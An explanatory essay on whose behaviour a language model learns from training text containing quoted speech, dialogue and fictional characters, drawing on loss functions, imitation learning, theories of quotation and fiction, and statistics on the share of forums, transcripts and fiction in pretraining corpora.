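# Quoted Speech, Dialogue and Fictional Characters in Language Model Training: Whose Behaviour Does the Model Learn?

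## Predicting a text with several voices

Language models learn to write by predicting text that people have already written, such as books, news reports, web pages and forum threads. Much of this text contains the words of more than one person. A novelist writes lines for a murderer, a reporter quotes a minister she thinks is lying, and strangers argue under a recipe. Developers build AI assistants from these models, so anyone who wants to know how an assistant will behave has to ask whose behaviour the model learned, and whether words that their writer never meant as advice can still affect the advice it gives.

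A few invented lines hold most of the difficulty:

> The pale mushrooms in the basket were deadly. Victor had picked them that morning to poison his guests. He carried the dish to the table, smiled and said, "They are safe. My grandmother cooked them every autumn." Ines, a pharmacist, turned one over with her fork and said, "They are not safe. Nobody should eat them."

One author wrote this passage in three voices. The narrator and Ines tell the truth about the mushrooms. Victor lies about them, but no competent reader would think the author recommends the dish.

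### What the loss measures

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but a twelve-word German title in the same textbook comes to 27 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", it might give 0.44 to "all" and 0.08 to "that".

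Training needs a measure of how far off a prediction was, and this measure is the loss. For next-token prediction it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came:

loss = −log p(token that came | text so far)

With natural logarithms, the loss for "all" in the example is 0.82, and the loss for "that" would have been 2.53. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability nears 0. Training averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch of text and then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to reduce the average.

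Suppose that partway through training, a model gives three tokens from the story the probabilities below, counting each word as one token. The figures are made up, and real ones would depend on how often liars like Victor appear in the training text.

| Text so far ends with | Token that came | Speaker | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the basket were" | deadly | narrator | 0.20 | 1.61 |
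| "smiled and said, 'They are" | safe | Victor | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| "with her fork and said, 'They are" | not | Ines | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The model gave "deadly" and "safe" a probability of 0.20 each, so both words have a loss of 1.61, even though "deadly" is true and "safe" is a lie told to kill people. Probability is the formula's only input, so it has no term for who is speaking, whether the statement is true, or whether the author endorses it as true or right. Ines's "not" has a lower loss only because the model gave it a higher probability.

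The correction is also the same for "deadly" and "safe". A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of the token that appears in the text is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is −0.8 for both words, so a training step pushes equally hard to raise either score. The step also pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. If the model had put 0.30 on "deadly" after Victor's "They are", training would lower that probability, even though "deadly" is the true word.

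*Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, describes the natural sequence of words as its own supervision, so nobody has to label the data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that, as a result, no statement in the text is marked true or false, and the data consist only of examples of fluent language. It uses this to explain why models confidently state falsehoods that no one taught them. Victor's case is a little different, because the author deliberately put the falsehood in the data.

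A predictor can distinguish the lie from the truth even though the formula is the same for both, because its probabilities depend on the text before each token. The word "safe" follows a statement that the mushrooms are deadly, a description of a man who wants his guests dead, and a verb of speech. During training, the model also gets the real text at every position, whatever it predicted for the position before (the textbook's term is teacher forcing), so the input for Ines's line includes both the narrator's sentence and Victor's lie.

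The push on "safe" changes weights that the model uses for every other text as well. It might make "safe" likelier after a poisoner is introduced, or after any mention of wild mushrooms, or some of each. The loss on one passage doesn't determine which. Field guides, cookbooks and other murder stories all affect the same weights, so training on them will tend to reverse a change that helps predict Victor's words but makes predictions of field guides worse. Much of the debate is about how completely this happens.

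### From predictor to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web. Llama 3.1 405B, one model that Jurafsky and Martin mention, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers usually remove duplicate pages, boilerplate, and adult or toxic material first, but none of these filters separates the sentences on a page by speaker. If a story like Victor's passes the filters, the model trains on all of it, and his lines count towards the loss along with everyone else's.

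The result is a base model. It generates text by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding that token to the text and repeating, and it will continue whatever text it is given. Jurafsky and Martin show an early model that was told to translate "The small dog" into French and produced "The small dog crossed the road." A base model would write a line for Victor if the story it was given stopped at "smiled and said", and a line for Ines if it stopped at her fork.

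Post-training turns a base model into one that answers. It usually starts with instruction tuning, where the model still predicts tokens, but on instructions paired with suitable responses, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Developers may then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers to problems that a program can check, such as arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin point out that preference alignment, unlike instruction tuning, also gives the model examples of what not to say. Pretraining has no such negative examples, so it treated Victor's lie as a positive one.

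The assistant is the character whose turns a chat model writes in a conversation with a user. The model receives the conversation as one running text with markers for whose turn it is, so this too is a text with several voices. For this reason, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the assistant from the model that writes it and describes the assistant as roughly like a character in a story the model generates. The paper notes that a base model can already play a crude assistant if the prompt is laid out as a dialogue. One early prompt of this sort contained fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely this account describes a model after post-training.

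### Policies, dispositions and the missing expert

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action in each situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of methods by which machines learn from watching others, write an expert's policy as π: S → Δ(A). Here S is the set of situations, A the set of actions, and Δ(A) the set of probability distributions over those actions. A language model fits the definition if the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses this notation for the next-token loss on a whole sequence:

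loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the text up to position t and aₜ is the token that came there. One can speak of Victor's policy in the same sense: given who he is and what he wants, some next words are likelier from him than others.

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as helping people or lying whenever it is advantageous. It is coarser than a policy, which includes details such as assigning a probability of 0.20 to "safe" after one particular paragraph. The distinction matters because a good predictor has to represent dispositions that it need not have. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that producing this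 continuation requires representing what Linda and David each believe and want, as well as the story's implicit author. This does not establish whether the model itself has a disposition to undermine colleagues.

The loss above is also the loss of behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. A researcher records what a demonstrator did in many situations and trains a policy to give those actions high probability. According to *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), the conventional setting has a single, typically optimal expert, and most of the literature builds its datasets that way. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) find that behavioural cloning and well-known later methods assume one near-optimal expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis allow for several demonstrators but call them collectively "the expert",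 and say the aim is to replicate the expert's behaviour, generally without expecting to do better. They add that the learner gets only the action the expert chose, such as a right turn at a crossroads, and not the probabilities behind the choice, such as 80 per cent right and 20 per cent left. Similarly, a predictor gets Victor's one statement that the mushrooms are safe, but not the probability that he would say so.

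Researchers who work with real demonstrators know that the assumption is too generous. Treating all of them as equally good, warn Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, means taking on the weaknesses of the poor ones. Their illustration is a chess program that learns from a large set of games, some by grandmasters and some by novices. The data do not give the players' skill, but they do give who played which game, and the method estimates skill from that. It treats each player's choices as a blend of the best policy and pure chance:

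πᵢ(a | s) = ρ · π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

where π\* is the best policy, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is player i's expertise in that situation. Pan and colleagues put a second, worse policy in the place of pure chance, so that errors can have a pattern.

Neither method quite fits the dinner-table story. Victor is a competent pharmacist who is lying, and if his errors were purely random, he would be as likely to say something meaningless about the mushrooms as to call them safe. Both methods also assume that there is one best policy, which the demonstrators follow to varying degrees, and it is hard to say what that policy would be here. If the task is to give sound advice about mushrooms, Ines performs it and Victor does the opposite. If the task is to write a murder story, which is the task that the next-token loss scores, "safe" is the right word at that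 point. The methods also need to know which demonstrator produced which act, but a web page has no separate labels for this. It has names, quotation marks and phrases like "and said", which are themselves tokens to predict.

One could defend the assumption by counting authors instead of speakers. A single person wrote the passage, so the behaviour it shows is writing, and copying that behaviour means writing such stories, not serving the dinners they describe. I think this is the most natural defence, but it means we can no longer read the author's own beliefs directly from the text.

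This defence is natural, but it means we can no longer infer what the author believes directly from the sentences. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines an encyclopedia in which some contributors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both, including any contradictions between them. A single contributor writes each article and includes only what he believes, so a page calling the same mushrooms safe and not safe could come only from someone who believed both. The author of Victor and Ines does not believe both. Andreas deliberately simplifies the case, and he allows that a model may also represent agents whom a text merely mentions. Even so, counting authors helps only within one document, because the web has many authors who disagree.

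### The two questions

A predictor trained on text like this might learn the author's policy, or a mixture of the speakers' policies, weighted by how likely each of them is to be speaking. It might also learn something closer to a set of separate policies, with the context determining whether it uses Victor's or Ines's. Saying which it learns requires some account of who is speaking in a text, since the author, narrator and character can differ.

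The other question is whether speech that its author rejects affects what the model does when it speaks for itself. Answering one question does not answer the other. A model could confine Victor's manner to characters like him while it is only continuing stories, and still draw on that manner later, when post-training has it play a new character and some feature of the training examples happens to suit a poisoner. Or it could confuse its speakers badly in fiction and still behave well as an assistant, because post-training had corrected the fault in that role.

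"For itself" also needs defining. Andreas holds that a model trained on the writings of people with incompatible beliefs should not be expected to hold any belief as a whole, and that the only beliefs are those of whichever agent it is modelling at the time. On that view, a base model has no voice of its own for Victor to corrupt. A post-trained model does have a candidate for such a voice, its default persona, which it shows when nothing in the prompt asks for another. In a chat model, this is the assistant. The test case is then a user who describes some pale mushrooms from the garden and asks the assistant whether they are safe. Victor's line had a small part in setting the weights that produce the answer.

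## Who speaks: author, narrator, character and quoted source

When Victor tells his guests that the mushrooms are safe, he says the sentence, but a writer made it up. Ordinary English uses the word "speaker" for both of them. The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into separate roles in "Footing", an essay on face-to-face talk. His division also works for written documents, though it fits liars and fictional characters less well.

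### Goffman's division of the speaker

In *Forms of Talk*, Goffman (1981) distinguished three roles in speaking. The animator produces the words, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish and who answers for them. In ordinary conversation, one person usually fills all three roles. When a court clerk reads a witness's deposition aloud, the clerk is only the animator, and the witness is still the author and the principal.

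Goffman's term "author" is awkward for documents, because people also call a reporter the author of an article full of other people's words. It is clearer to use "author" for whoever composed the document and "the person who chose the words" for Goffman's role.

A press spokesman who says "The company regrets the delay" is the animator. A lawyer may have chosen the words, and the company is the principal, whatever the spokesman privately thinks. Goffman notes that a principal is always someone acting in a particular capacity, and that the same person can switch capacities from one sentence to the next, as people do when they "change hats" in a committee meeting. If a journalist asks the spokesman for his own opinion and he gives it, he becomes the principal.

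When a minister gives a ghostwritten speech, the minister is both animator and principal, but the ghostwriter, who may vote for another party, chose the words. If an interpreter translates the speech as the minister gives it, three people contribute to each sentence. The printed version usually carries only the minister's name.

Suppose a forum user called Anna writes, "Peel the cap and it's fine to eat." Another user, Ben, quotes her line in his reply and adds, "Please don't do this." Ben has reproduced Anna's words, but she chose them and is their principal. If he had added "Works for me" instead, he would have become a principal too. The quoted line would be the same in either reply, so a reader can tell whether Ben endorses it only from his comment. An author endorses a statement by standing behind it as true, or an act by standing behind it as right, and can report or depict either without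 endorsing it.

Victor's line is an example of what Goffman calls embedding. Someone who says "I said shut the window" about an incident many years ago puts an earlier self into the sentence as a figure. The person talking now is the animator, and the earlier self is an embedded animator, who exists only in the world of the story. Goffman also allows embedded authors and principals, and says that a speaker can embed anybody, including mythical people. So Victor is the embedded principal of "They are safe", and the novelist chose the words but is not their principal.

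Embedding also applies to quotations of real people. In *Interactive Footing* (2007), Charles Goodwin analyses a conversation in which a woman called Ann quotes her husband, Don. Goodwin counts both as speakers of the line. Ann voices it, and Don is accountable for its wording. Ann also shows what she thinks of his having said it, so the line carries both people's attitudes.

Goffman describes the "principal" both as someone whose beliefs the words express and as someone who is committed to what the words say, but a liar fits only the second description. Victor tells his guests that the mushrooms are safe, and they could rightly hold him to it, but he believes the opposite. Commitment and belief are therefore separate questions. Victor's author neither believes the claim nor is committed to it.

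### Ways of passing on another person's words

A writer can use a word to talk about the world or mention it to talk about the word itself. "Ines picked up a fork" uses "fork", while "'Fork' has four letters" mentions it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) describes the contrast as clear in simple examples but very hard to define in a way that all theorists would accept. The same distinction applies to whole sentences. A toxicologist who writes "'Peeling makes them safe' is a myth" is mentioning a claim to deny it.

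Direct speech presents the speaker's words: Victor said, "They are safe." Indirect speech gives the content in the reporter's words: Victor said that the death caps were safe. In the indirect version, Victor still makes the claim, but the reporter chose the term "death caps", which Victor would never have used in front of his guests.

Newspapers often mix the two, as in 'Victor said that the mushrooms were "perfectly safe"'. The quoted words help state his claim and also show that he used them. Pronouns inside such quotations can refer from the quoted speaker's point of view rather than the writer's. In the encyclopedia's example, a news report quotes Alan Greenspan calling his agreement with Robert Reich "quite a surprise to both of us", where "us" means Greenspan and Reich, not the reporters.

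Writers use scare quotes to distance themselves from a word, as in *The "safe" mushrooms put six people in hospital*. The word need not come from any particular speaker. A journalist who puts "sexting" in quotation marks may only be indicating that other people use the term.

Free indirect discourse is narration that takes on a character's thoughts without quotation marks or a phrase like "he thought": *Victor stirred the pan. Tomorrow he would be rich, and how easily the fools had come!* The words "he would" are the narrator's, since Victor would think "I will". But "tomorrow" means the day after the scene, as it would for Victor, and "fools" is his opinion of his guests. A reader who misses the shift will attribute the insult to the narrator or the author. At Gustave Flaubert's 1857 trial over *Madame Bovary*, the prosecutor argued that the novel glorified adultery. He read out passages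 that included Emma Bovary's delight at having a lover, which Flaubert narrates partly in free indirect discourse. The court acquitted Flaubert.

Quotation marks are therefore an imperfect guide to who is speaking. Free indirect discourse doesn't use them, and some novelists, such as Cormac McCarthy, omit them from dialogue. They can also mislead when they are present. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, A calls *The Godfather II* a total snooze, and B replies that the critic Pauline Kael said this "total snooze" is a defining moment in American cinema. B names Kael, but the quoted words are A's. On a shoebox packet that reads Do not "eat"!, the marks don't indicate a quotation.

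The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known account of quotation marks in his 1979 paper "Quotation". He argues that they point to the words inside them and mean roughly "the expression a token of which is here", where a token is one particular written or spoken instance of an expression. He rewrites "'Alice swooned' is a sentence" as "Alice swooned. The expression of which this is a token is a sentence." The quoted words are then no longer part of the sentence about them. The novelist's sentence about Victor becomes, in the same way, "They are safe. Victor said the expression of which that is a token." The novelist displays Victor's words and says only that Victor produced them. Davidson allows that a writer can point at words while also using them, which is how he explains mixed quotation.

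One objection to Davidson's theory is that people quote without any marks. People introducing themselves aloud don't say "My name is, quote, Donald", so nothing seems to point to the name. Davidson's defenders reply that the marks belong to the sentence's underlying logical form even when nobody pronounces them, or that unmarked cases are a different phenomenon and need their own theory. The encyclopedia reports no consensus on this or on most other questions about quotation.

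Davidson's account is about the words on display and leaves open how closely they match what the person said. In "Quotations as Demonstrations" (1990), Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig compare quoting with other kinds of demonstration, such as imitating a friend's limp, where the performer shows some features and leaves out the rest. In *Be Saying Quotations as Demonstrations of Stance*, Pennesi summarises their view as being that everyday quotations need not be attempts to reproduce the original words. Pennesi studied meetings about pollution in a river near an Indigenous community, where people on different sides used "be saying" quotations to act out opposing positions on the water and on whose knowledge counted.

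Written quotations can also be inexact. A scholar can write that Kant said concepts without intuition "are empty", although Kant wrote in German. Reporters tidy up hesitations and grammar. The quoted person is usually still responsible for the claim, but someone else may have chosen some of the words.

### What an author of fiction does

The sentence "The pale mushrooms in the basket were deadly" could appear in a police report. In a novel, it tells nobody anything about a real basket. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, asked what the novelist is doing when she writes it. He compared a *New York Times* article by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a lieutenant potters in a garden near Dublin in 1916. Shanahan is making assertions, and Searle lists the rules that apply to them:

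- She commits herself to the truth of what she says.
- She must be in a position to give evidence or reasons for it.
- It must not already be obvious to both her and her readers.
- She commits herself to believing it.

If Shanahan breaks these rules, her readers can call her mistaken, careless or dishonest. The rules don't apply to Murdoch, so no one can accuse her of insincerity for not believing that the lieutenant exists.

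Searle answers that Murdoch pretends to make assertions. He distinguishes pretending to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service, which is deception, from pretending to be Nixon in a game of charades, which is not, and says novelists pretend in the second way. Murdoch really writes the sentences, but under conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion without changing what the words mean. In a first-person story, the author also pretends to be the narrator, as Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson making assertions about Sherlock Holmes. Searle compares the text of a play to a recipe, since most of it consists of instructions to actors on how to pretend.

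On this account, Victor's author pretends to report an assertion. Within the story, Victor really makes that assertion and breaks the rule that speakers must believe what they assert. Searle argues that lying, unlike fiction, needs no conventions of its own, because a liar breaks an existing rule.

Searle concludes that only the author's intentions make a text fiction, not its wording or grammar. Roland and So (2026) contrast his view in *Generative AI & Fictionality* with that of the literary theorist Ann Banfield, who proposed grammatical features as "signposts" of fiction. The two views are partly compatible. Free indirect discourse is much more common in novels than in police reports, so it is good evidence of fiction, but a hoaxer could put it in a false memoir. Both a reader and a predictor have to rely on this kind of evidence to judge whether a text is fiction.

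Searle thinks a novel can also contain real assertions by its author, such as Tolstoy's opening to *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families. His test for an author's commitments is what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake if Dr Watson never existed, but he did if Holmes walks from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route. By this test, the author of a realistic murder story might have made a mistake if Victor killed his guests with ordinary button mushrooms. She doesn't endorse anything Victor says, but she may be committed to some of what the story implies about poisons.

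Some philosophers reject the idea that storytelling is pretence and hold that it is a distinct speech act, like asserting or promising. Manuel García-Carpintero defends this view in *Predelli on Fictional Discourse*. Searle had already argued against it. He says that the act a sentence performs generally depends on its meaning, so if sentences in novels performed a special act, they would need special meanings, and readers would have to learn the language again. A defender can answer that the same sentence often performs different acts without changing its meaning. "The job will be done by three o'clock" can be a promise from a builder or a prediction from a neighbour. I think this answer considerably weakens Searle's argument, but both sides agree that the novelist does not assert what her characters say.

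Martinich (2017) asks whether a statement is literal if its author is only pretending to exaggerate. One can reply using Searle's distinction between "literal" and "serious", which he treats as independent. A novelist can write an exaggeration that is neither, and in writing it she makes no statement of her own.

Searle explains what the novelist does, but not what is true in the resulting story. *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) addresses that second question. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, a claim is true in a story if it is true in the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and everything else is as close as possible to our world, or to the world as the community that produced the story believed it to be. This lets readers fill in what the text leaves out. For example, it is true in the dinner story that Ines has a heart, although no sentence mentions it.

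The two versions can give different answers. People once widely believed that a silver spoon turns black in a pot of poisonous mushrooms. Suppose an old tale ends with a cook stirring a pot of mushrooms with a silver spoon that stays bright. The dish is safe if we fill in the story from the beliefs of the people who first told it, but it might still be deadly if we fill it in from the real world.

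Saul Kripke objected that a story might come true by coincidence and still be fiction. A real pharmacist called Victor, for example, might have done everything the novel describes. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, replied that the telling is part of the story. Even if a real poisoning happened to match the novel, the novel would not be a record handed down by someone who knew about it. Lewis had thought this reply an artificial way to avoid the objection until he read Kendall Walton, who treats fiction as a game in which storytellers pretend to pass on information and audiences pretend to learn it.

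Lewis also warns that fiction can spread error. Readers may assume that an author's general picture of the world is accurate even though the events are invented, but the author may be mistaken or may want to deceive them.

Characters and plots can also convey an attitude that no sentence states. In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), the critic Wayne Booth called the source of this attitude the implied author, meaning the version of the writer, with values and judgements, that a reader infers from the choices made in the work. The implied author of a cruel satire may be much harsher than the person who wrote it. Booth calls a narrator reliable if he speaks or acts in accordance with the norms of the work, and unreliable otherwise. According to Roland and So, the literary theorist James Phelan holds that readers follow characters as people pursuing their own ends while staying aware that someone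 invented them for a purpose.

### One writer or several

In a court transcript or a forum thread, several real people choose their own words and are responsible for them, whereas a novelist chooses the words of every character. A reporter who paraphrases real people also chooses all the words. In "The minister denied knowing about the payments, and her rival called this absurd," the minister and her rival hold those positions, but the reporter chose the wording.

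The difference affects what a reader can infer. If Anna and Ben contradict each other in a thread, at least two people probably disagree, but a writer can make Victor and Ines contradict each other without any real people disagreeing. Ben's reply is also evidence of how a real person answers bad advice about mushrooms, while Victor's line is evidence of what a writer thinks a poisoner would say.

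Even transcripts are edited. Goffman notes that when folklorists and sociolinguists publish everyday stories, they often leave out the moments when the teller breaks off to correct a detail or comment on the tale. The remaining words are the teller's, but they make the teller sound more fluent than he or she was in person.

An edited interview falls between the two groups. The interviewee is a real person who chose most of the words and is committed to them, but an editor has cut, reordered and tidied the answers, sometimes with the interviewee's approval. Editing can change how firmly the interviewee seems to hold a view, as well as the style. Goffman published one lecture almost unrevised, and his introduction to it lists changes he could have made for print, including qualifying his sweeping pronouncements. An editor who did this to an interview would make the interviewee sound less certain.

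The interviewer's lines also need care because they can contain other people's claims. Steven Clayman's research, described in an Open University course, shows how broadcast interviewers shift their footing to ask provocative questions while appearing neutral. An interviewer who says "Your critics say you knew about the payments" is attributing the accusation to the critics.

### Hard cases

Plato wrote every line of his dialogues, including those of Socrates, a real man he had known, but he never appears as a speaker. In the *Phaedo*, about Socrates' last day, the narrator says that Plato was absent, probably ill. Readers cannot assume that Socrates speaks for Plato. In the *Parmenides*, a young Socrates cannot answer Parmenides' objections to the theory of Forms, which Socrates defends in other dialogues. Socrates is committed to what he says within the dialogue, but scholars have to argue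 case by case about whether Plato agrees.

Suppose one person runs two forum accounts and stages a debate about wild mushrooms between them. That person writes both sides, as a novelist would, but does so to deceive readers, like the man who pretends to be Nixon to fool the Secret Service. He may endorse one side and have written the other badly on purpose, or he may endorse neither and just want an audience. A genuine debate could contain exactly the same words, so a reader or a predictor with only the text might be unable to tell the two apart.

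A novel narrated by a liar is harder still. Suppose Victor tells the whole story and says, "I cooked my friends a harmless supper, and nobody was more shocked than I was." Some chapters later, he complains about the price of the gloves he wore to pick the mushrooms. No other voice corrects him. In Booth's terms, Victor is an unreliable narrator, and the implied author reveals his guilt to the reader by having him mention the gloves.

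Lewis's analysis has to make an exception here, because this narrator is not telling known facts. His example is a song about Ugly Dave, a one-eyed stockman whose boasts get wilder until he claims to be "duke of every blasted thing". Lewis says that the singer makes believe he is Dave telling lies. But Dave is pretending to tell the truth. Lewis was sure that pretending to be Dave pretending to tell the truth differs from pretending to be Dave telling the truth, but he could not explain how. Listeners can usually tell which it is because the boasts are too tall to believe, but that explains how they recognise the difference, not what the difference is.

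In Victor's novel, the author's rejection of him shows in how the details fit together rather than in any single sentence. The table gives the usual arrangement for each type of document, but individual documents can depart from it.

| Document | Who chose the words | Who endorses them | What marks a change of speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report with direct quotation | The source or a press office; the reporter selects | The source; the reporter vouches only that the source said them | Quotation marks and a name |
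| Paraphrased report | The reporter | The source, for the claim | "Said that", "denied", "according to" |
| Ghostwritten speech | The ghostwriter | The person who gives the speech | Nothing |
| Court transcript | Each participant | Each witness, for their own answers; lawyers speak for clients | Speaker labels |
| Forum thread | Each poster | Each poster, for their own posts; quoted lines depend on the reply | Usernames, quote boxes, indentation |
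| Edited interview | The interviewee and the editor | The interviewee, for the answers; the interviewer may endorse none of the questions | Names or typeface |
| Third-person novel | The novelist | Characters, within the story; the novelist, for some general claims | Quotation marks and verbs of speech; often nothing in free indirect discourse |
| Novel narrated by a liar | The novelist | Nobody sincerely; the narrator claims them as true | Often nothing, since one voice tells everything |
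| Play | The playwright | Characters, within the play | Names before the lines |
| Philosophical dialogue | The philosopher | Characters, within the dialogue; the philosopher's own view is open | Names, or "he said" |
| Debate staged with two accounts | One person | That person, for one side or neither | Usernames, which mislead |

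## How much training text is fiction, dialogue, transcripts and forums

Pretraining data includes nearly every kind of document in the table above, but developers seldom publish the amount of each. They usually describe their text by source, and a source such as "web pages" can include both murder stories and washing-machine manuals. The best public figures come from researchers who have sorted web pages by kind. Those figures are for whole pages, so estimating how many of the words belong to speakers like Victor takes some guesswork.

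### Sorting web pages by format

Most of the text in open pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes copies of much of the public web. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool used to sort some of this text into 24 topics, such as health or sport, and separately into 24 formats, meaning a page's style, purpose and origin.

To build it, they used Llama 3.1 405B to label about 100,000 pages by format. Running such a large model on a whole corpus would cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels and ran that on 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, after removing junk and duplicates. Each page gets a single format, and a format's share is the percentage of the corpus's tokens that are on its pages. The table gives the shares of six formats.

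| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter | Mix tuned to two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Audio transcript | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

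Some of these categories are broader than their names suggest. Creative writing covers poems and song lyrics as well as short stories and chapters of novels, so fiction makes up less than 1.9 per cent of the cleaned corpus. Audio transcripts include newspaper interviews, court hearings, films, podcasts and lectures. Comment sections include discussion forums such as Reddit, because the language models could not confidently tell the two apart. Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange have their own category.

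Comment sections, transcripts, creative writing and question-and-answer forums together make up 13.5 per cent of the cleaned corpus. Developers usually score each page of such a corpus with a quality filter and train only on the pages that score best. The choice of filter greatly affects how much of these formats they keep.

FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. When Wettig and colleagues used it to select 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, the share of the four formats fell to 8.6 per cent. DCLM-fasttext scores pages by their similarity to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. It raised the share of the four formats to 25.5 per cent, nearly tripled that of creative writing and cut that of news by more than half. Two developers who applied these different filters to the same crawl could therefore end up with a fourfold difference in stories and poems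 without deciding anything about fiction.

The last column shows the mix of formats predicted to give the best scores on two tests, MMLU (exam-style questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning). Wettig and colleagues based the prediction on 512 small models trained on different mixes. The predicted mix contains almost no creative writing or transcripts, but more than three times the original share of question-and-answer forums.

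The classifier agreed with Llama 3.1 405B on 91.8 per cent of test pages, and on 80.5 per cent for the format with the lowest agreement. These figures exclude the roughly one-fifth of pages on which Llama was less than 75 per cent confident. Errors matter most for the small categories. If the classifier wrongly put 2 per cent of the personal-blog text under creative writing, that text would make up about a quarter of the creative-writing share.

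### Recent open corpora

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists the sources of all 5.93 trillion tokens in the models' pretraining mix. Common Crawl supplies 76.1 per cent, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent and computer code 6.9 per cent. Most of the rest is mathematical text, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up 0.04 per cent. The mix has no separate source of books, forums or subtitles.

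Earlier Ai2 work had used or tried some of these sources. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus that included public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. The *OLMoE* (2024) researchers tried adding Reddit to their data mix, found no consistent gain on benchmarks, and had no strong intuition about why. The Olmo 3 team considered a source for pretraining only if it could yield enough tokens to affect a model trained on trillions of them.

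Stories and forum threads still reach Olmo 3 through its web pages, but the published tables don't show their share. The team used WebOrganizer to sort pages by topic and left out the format labels. Topic is a poor guide to fiction, because Wettig and colleagues instructed their model to classify a book excerpt about a first date as social life rather than literature.

Two of the team's choices probably had opposite effects on the share of stories. The team greatly raised the share of science and software pages, which are unlikely to contain many stories. But it trained its quality filter partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good pages, as was done for DCLM-fasttext, which favoured stories and comment threads. The team applied the filter within each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. It also dropped very long documents, which may have removed some novels posted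 as a single page.

After pretraining, the Olmo 3 team trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, a stage it calls midtraining. By the team's own labels, about 57 per cent of this text is synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote it. GPT-4o mini produced 5.9 per cent of the total by rewriting Reddit posts and comments from academic forums as multiple-choice questions, in which the original writers no longer appear as separate speakers. Another 1.1 per cent consists of instructions and responses separated by blank lines instead of speaker markers, so the model has to infer from the content where the user stops and the assistant starts.

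*The Common Pile v0.1* has far more text with several voices. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled its eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They included text with several voices on purpose, and expected online discussions to help a model follow the structure of a conversation. Each Stack Exchange document holds a question, its answers and the comments on both. Each document from the Ubuntu software community's chat channels, which go back to 2004, holds everything people posted in one channel in one day. The British parliamentary record supplies Commons debates from 1918 onwards, with each session kept whole.

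The corpus also contains transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos, totalling more than 470,000 hours. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, that is about 4.2 billion words, or some 5.5 billion tokens. Each pass through the transcripts would make up about half a per cent of a training run of one trillion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their smaller sources about six times in a run of that length, so a source's share of the corpus can differ a lot from its share of training.

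Licence rules affect which characters appear in the training text. Books published in the United States before 1929 are in the public domain, and the Common Pile includes more than 130,000 of them from one collection. Most of its novels are therefore about a century old or older, and their dialogue is in the style of that time. Kandpal and colleagues add that personal blogs and hobby sites, which are common in ordinary web crawls, are poorly represented in the Common Pile.

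### Earlier corpora

Novels once made up a much larger share of training text. Roland and So recount that OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, many of them romance and fantasy. Google trained its model BERT on the same collection plus the English Wikipedia. Roland and So use BERT to study how novels change a model's output.

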